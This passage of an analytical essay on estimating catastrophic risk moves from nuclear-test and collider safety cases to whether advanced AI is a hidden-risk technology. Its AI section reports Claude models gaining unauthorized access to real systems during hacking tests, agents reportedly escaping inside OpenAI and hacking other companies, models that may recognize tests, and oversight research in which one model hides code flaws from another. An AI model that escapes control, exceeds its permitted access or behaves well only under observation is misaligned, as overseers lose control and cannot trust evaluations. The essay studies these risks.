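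Bethe said publicly that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say something like it, because he never corrected an article that portrayed him as taking risks with humanity's future. But LA-602 contains no probability of disaster and no result from which one could calculate it.

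The figure is therefore useless as a measure of the risk. It may still be evidence of how much risk Compton was prepared to accept, but that evidence comes from a single interview, given fourteen years after the test.

### Castle Bravo and two cases outside physics

The hydrogen bomb that American scientists exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 is the standard example of a nuclear calculation that went wrong. They expected Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, and it yielded 15. Its fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. When the lighter isotope, lithium-6, absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a sufficiently fast neutron splits that as well:

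⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

The reaction produced tritium that the designers had not expected, and it released a neutron that could cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the Bravo error happened in a hard science, to people who knew that the stakes were high. The error is weaker evidence against LA-602 than it may seem, because the Bravo team wanted the most accurate yield they could get, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit and exaggerated every doubtful quantity. Exaggeration guards against a wrong number, but not against a reaction that nobody has listed. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, the one by which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into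 radioactive carbon-14. That reaction could not have ignited the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the atmosphere's relative concentration of carbon-14.

Sometimes nobody makes a safety calculation. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 for research on the ozone layer, described such a case in his Nobel lecture. Manufacturers filled refrigerators and spray cans with chlorine compounds called CFCs for reasons unrelated to ozone. Bromine destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine does. Crutzen thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened worldwide in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to find the cause.

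The warning about mirror life came early. Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but living things use only one. Some biologists hoped to build bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards that goal, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and urged researchers not to create them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Scientists have since held a series of meetings on where research should stop, starting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The danger could have been identified years earlier, but identifying it took immunologists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists.

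### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues add what this leaves out. Write X for the disaster and A for the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The reader's estimate should be

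P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A finding that the disaster is impossible would barely lower this total, because it would reduce only the first term to zero.

When a report puts a risk close to zero, a flaw in its calculation is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost every other possible value is higher. For middling probabilities, the true risk could just as easily be lower than reported.

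Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to estimate the chance that it is flawed. Lord Kelvin's theory led him to put the Earth's age at only 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The theory behind the Castle Bravo test was adequate, but the model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

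They also collect error rates. If every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would probably be retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

These rates come from other fields, but the collider record gives no reason to assume that physicists do much better. The supernova limit of Dar and colleagues rests on an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, which is far higher than the risk it reports. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap that the selection effect had left in its safety case. The legal scholar Eric Johnson describes an engineering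 error in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. An LHC magnet unit burst during a test in 2007, and the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC by working backwards from a tolerable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below

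1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

"Probing the Improbable" generously assumes that the LHC's safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the total risk below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of disaster *given* a flaw must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or about 0.15 per cent. The paper finds no good reason to be so confident without a further argument, and concludes that the 2008 safety report should not have settled the question.

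### How much the formula can tell

The formula is beyond dispute because it follows from the axioms of probability. Its inputs are harder to establish, especially the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what value to give this probability, and they use one in a thousand in their first example. With one in a million, the final answer would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the reported risk. With one in ten, it would be 10⁻⁴. The reader's guess at this one input can therefore change the result by a factor of 50,000.

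The guess at how likely a safety report is to be flawed and the guess at how likely disaster is if it is flawed must also use the same definition of a flaw. Rates of retraction and dosing errors include mistakes of every kind, and most mistakes in a safety report would not make the experiment more dangerous. The wrong lunar collision rate in the first RHIC review, for example, did not make a killer strangelet more likely. If such slips count as flaws, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be very low. That probability can be higher if only errors that would overturn the conclusion count, but such errors are rarer than the published rates suggest. Using the higher figure for both guesses overstates the danger.

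For the LHC, the 0.15 per cent threshold is easier to meet than Ord and colleagues suggest. Even if the safety argument failed, dangerous black holes would still need extra dimensions of the right kind, and would still have to survive and grow. A flaw in the argument would remove a reason for confidence without providing evidence that those conditions hold. A probability below 0.15 per cent is therefore quite defensible, though it is a judgement about speculative physics that nobody can check against a record of similar cases.

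Additional arguments help, provided they do not share the same weakness. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's layered black-hole analysis for this reason. But if the two arguments also share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000. The second argument then reduces the risk of failure by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand. Kent points out that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the astronomical limits also share assumptions.

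One objection to the method is that it could forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel. This argument works for pencils but is harder to apply to a new accelerator, because physicists have described mechanisms by which it might do harm, while its possible contribution to averting some other disaster is vague. The method therefore requires a prior judgement about which mechanisms deserve attention, and it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of, such as the lithium-7 reactions in 1954.

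Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value, the one in a billion risk still rises to about one in ten million. So even a sceptic should not treat a tiny reported probability as the actual risk. The formula is much more useful for showing that such a number is unreliable than for producing a better estimate.

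### What risk is acceptable

According to Kent, nobody seems to have seriously examined before RHIC started how improbable a catastrophe must be for an experiment to be justified. He multiplies the risk by the number of people who would die. With a world population of six billion, the main supernova limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest lunar limit that RHIC's reviewers offered allows 60,000. He argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it were *certain* to kill 120 people, and that standard principles of risk aversion make a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad when the expected deaths are the same. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called this multiplication "absurd", but it only restates the limit in a form that people can compare with other hazards.

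Kent draws a comparison with British nuclear waste policy, which does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied to the world's population, that standard would limit the yearly risk of killing everyone to about 10⁻¹⁵. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²². Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which would permit any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one. The far larger number of natural deaths would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

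These standards differ by a factor of ten million. Spread over 15 years of operation, the limit of 1,000 deaths that Ord and colleagues use as an illustration comes to a risk of 10⁻⁸ a year, while Kent's limit is 10⁻¹⁵. If a calculation has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, it can show that an experiment meets Kent's standard only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 10⁻¹¹. Kent concedes that his limits may be too strict once one counts the benefits of research, but he still wants society to agree on a limit in advance. That would at least prevent reviewers from calculating a risk first and then declaring it acceptable. Kent also thinks that further theory and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk.

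### Who should review

The people who understand a frontier experiment best usually want it to go ahead. The five people who assessed the LHC's safety in 2008 all came from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written the black-hole analysis on which the group relied. His co-author, Giddings, was expecting a visiting post at CERN. John Ellis, another member of the group, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson also cites a CERN official who said staff were told to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small.

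None of this means the physics is wrong. CERN published its arguments, so outsiders could challenge them, and at least one astrophysicist did. Johnson argues that because a judge cannot check the mathematics, the judge should consider whether the reviewers' careers depend on the outcome, how many judgement calls the argument needs, and whether the same scientists are as confident about risks outside their own field. He notes that the physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from the LHC while warning that financial experts had overlooked unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. Such signs can justify asking for a second opinion, but a judge cannot use them to determine whether a black hole would evaporate.

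Kent suggests appointing a second team to search for flaws in the case for safety. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue team" to try to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" to try to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. This approach is probably best at catching mistakes in modelling and arithmetic. Two teams trained in the same physics may share its errors, which is a reason to recruit from neighbouring fields, as the mirror-life group did.

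Measurement by people with no stake in the answer is better still, where it is possible. This happened more or less by accident at Oak Ridge in the 1950s, because for security reasons nobody directly told Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters why the government wanted to know how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

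## Whether advanced AI could be a Type-0 technology

In an endnote to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be a real-world case of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Any catastrophe would then result from the rivalry between developers.

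The same technology could also cause a Type-0 accident, because a vulnerability's type depends partly on what people know and why they proceed. For an accident to be Type-0, the risk would have to be hidden, devastation would have to be the default outcome, and developers would have to go ahead by mistake even if they had no rivals.

### Is the risk hidden?

The general danger of AI is openly discussed, and people who build AI have described it in stronger terms than anyone in charge of a collider has ever used about a collider's risks. In September 2026 CBS News reported that a senior researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 19,000-word essay that disaster is plausible because AI is unpredictable, according to Semafor's summary.

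People can know about a danger in general and still miss the particular failure that matters, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7. An AI developer could likewise list every way it can think of that its model might cause a disaster, have outsiders review the list, and still release a model that causes one in a way nobody listed. That failure would be hidden in the sense required for a Type-0 vulnerability.

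Small failures of this kind have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Everyone involved knew the models might be able to hack, since the tests were meant to examine that, but they didn't know the models could reach real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth dated from January, and staff discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

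A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives another example. Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help defend against chemical and biological misuse. Neither failure came close to devastating civilization, but people who were looking for problems missed both.

### Is devastation the default outcome?

Existing AI systems clearly fail this part of the test, since companies have sold them for years without devastating civilization. Superintelligence is the serious candidate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, devastation is the default outcome of building superintelligence this way.

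An estimate that advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe is harder to classify. It could mean a 10 per cent credence that current methods lead almost inevitably to disaster, which would give AI a one in ten chance of being a Type-0 technology, with devastation as its default outcome. Or it could mean that the outcome depends on many accidents of timing and management, and that about one attempt in ten would end badly. In that case the default outcome is survival, so the technology is not Type-0, even if the odds are alarming. People who give such estimates in public rarely explain which they mean.

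In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, said that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The lack of such an argument is a good reason to withhold approval, but it isn't evidence that disaster is the default outcome. Irving also expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence, which would make the record of earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

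### Would coordinated developers go ahead?

People inside the industry mostly describe a Type-2a problem. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) complains that company leaders admit their work has a sizable chance of destroying humanity, then excuse themselves by promising to race more safely than their competitors.

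Amodei's public position also suggests that rivalry matters. Semafor reported his view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, counts him among the industry leaders who think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down would presumably go more slowly if it had no rivals, though it might not stop. Such statements are imperfect evidence of what the companies would do, because blaming rivals is convenient.

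Bostrom has since examined what a coordinated world might choose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

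(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A coordinated world could also wait while researchers made the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's simplest timing model implies that waiting is worthwhile only while that risk is above

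(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and, with the life expectancies above, the threshold is about 19 per cent. If the risk started at 50 per cent, the planners would wait about nine years and then launch. They would accept nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone, whereas Kent proposed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a physics experiment.

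Much of this difference comes from what each calculation counts. Kent was considering an experiment that would save nobody's life, whereas Bostrom weighs the risk against 170,000 daily deaths. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and he acknowledges earlier work showing that counting them can make very long delays worthwhile. Giving less weight to distant years of life, or being averse to risk, usually favors a longer wait as well. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing. Still, the analysis makes it plausible that a well-coordinated world would build superintelligence knowing it might be fatal.

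Suppose that such a world launched at a 19 per cent risk of disaster, and the disaster happened. It would not be Type-2a, because rivalry would not have caused it. It would not properly be Type-0 either, because the planners would have estimated the risk correctly and nothing would have been hidden. Bostrom's typology has no obvious place for an informed gamble that everybody agreed to take.

A Type-0 catastrophe would require the planners to underestimate the risk. They might wait, study the system, and launch it at an estimated risk of one in a thousand, when an undetected flaw made disaster almost certain. In practice, rivalry would probably contribute too, by shortening the study that might have found the flaw, so an actual AI catastrophe could easily be a mixture of the two types.

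### The "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on the collider bound twenty years earlier, proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people would lose control of a very capable system before releasing it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after the odds that Arthur Compton supposedly accepted for the first atomic bomb test. Tegmark estimated it at above 90 per cent for a race to build AI with general human-level abilities.

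Tegmark and three colleagues tried to measure part of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which examines how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They used four games, including a debate and a game in which one model hides a flaw in computer code and another has to find it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system led by 400 Elo points, a lead at which a chess player would be expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Even with a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger system, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three games.

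A Compton constant would be a best guess, whereas a collider bound is an upper limit that the true risk does not exceed if the argument behind it is sound. The guess would be about a system that nobody has built, extrapolated from games or weaker models. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as losing control, while the Earth turning into strange matter is an unambiguous outcome.

Cotra writes that researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

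The number could still be useful if it came out high. Suppose a company reports a risk of 90 per cent. A reader thinks there is an even chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if it is. By the argument-failure formula, the reader's estimate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

That is still far too high for almost anyone. If the company instead reports one in a million and the reader has the same doubts, the estimate is about 5 per cent, or 50,000 times the reported risk. A Compton constant could therefore be a good reason to stop, but with present methods it could hardly show that a system was safe to launch.

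### Counting smaller failures

Researchers have no counterpart to the cosmic-ray argument for AI, because nature has not been producing superintelligences for billions of years where astronomers could see the results. But unlike collider physicists, who had no small strangelet disasters to study, AI developers can count the small failures that their systems have all the time and look for the causes.

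After finding its fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If N independent trials pass without a catastrophe, the rule that Kent applied to the Moon gives 95 per cent confidence that the chance per trial is below about 3/N. For 481 million trials, that limit would be about 6 in a billion. This would be little comfort, because a chance that small would still allow an average of three catastrophes in the next 481 million trials. The transcripts were also not independent trials of the same thing. Most showed no sign of the internet access that a model would need to do this kind of damage, and all four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner. The next model will also have different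 abilities from the models that produced the transcripts.

Deliberate tests have limits too. In one of his timing models, Bostrom supposes that developers think a system's risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and that a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. The average risk is 50 per cent before any test and about 20 per cent after a single pass. But a system with a 20 per cent risk still passes four tests out of five. By Bostrom's account, such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at measuring a modest risk.

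Bostrom's model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass as often as a safe one, so the results won't help developers tell the two apart. A model that recognizes a test wouldn't necessarily behave worse elsewhere, but its good behaviour in the test is much weaker evidence of safety.

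### The nearest equivalent of a collider review

Anthropic's risk report, published in August, is the closest thing AI has to the RHIC and LHC safety cases. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that depart from what the developers intend. The argument rests on eight claims, some of which serve as backups if others fail, as in the arguments about black holes. For example, the report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all settings without anyone noticing. If they are misaligned only in some settings, it claims, safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm.

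These layers could fail together, because a model that was better than expected at concealing its capabilities might defeat both the alignment tests and the safeguards. The chance that both fail is therefore not simply the product of their separate chances of failure. Anthropic lists stronger hidden capabilities among the limitations of its case. Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. A similar claim by the designers of Castle Bravo would have been false.

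METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

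Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of its case. The reason they found most convincing will stop applying as models improve. Physicists faced a milder version of this problem when they had to redo the black-hole calculations for a more powerful collider, but they could use theory to predict how the risk would change. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in its previous report.

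Other METR reviews were similarly mixed on a different danger, that AI could automate research and so speed up progress faster than people can manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

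METR is more independent than the CERN theorists who reviewed their own laboratory's machine, but outsiders are less able to check its work. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. A proof that black holes are harmless gives nobody a commercial advantage, so CERN could publish its whole argument.

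### One chance or many

How much developers can learn from the smaller failures depends on whether they will get another chance after a serious one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that they may not, because engineers can experiment freely only while an AI system is too weak to overpower humanity. In their view, the methods engineers develop must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually cannot repair after launch.

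The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to change how they work. They also expect people to adopt it most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, and to trust a system with major tasks only after it has performed reliably on minor ones. Mistakes should therefore appear while they are still small enough to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to such mistakes than rely on aligning models correctly in advance.

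To make their case, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that engineers would learn little about a stronger system from success with weaker ones, and that the stronger system could defeat every human countermeasure at its first attempt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These events support their claim that developers can lose control of systems they do not understand, but people survived these serious failures and were able to investigate them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that these systems were too weak to count, but unless they specify beforehand which abilities would make a system strong enough, they could give the same reply after any failure that people survive.

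Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that dangerous flaws will appear early, and that people will notice them in time and fix the causes faster than new models create further problems. The events of 2026 give them some support, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after such incidents. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes while its developer is still training or testing it. Anthropic also took seven months to find the January incident, which is a long time when a company may release several models a year.
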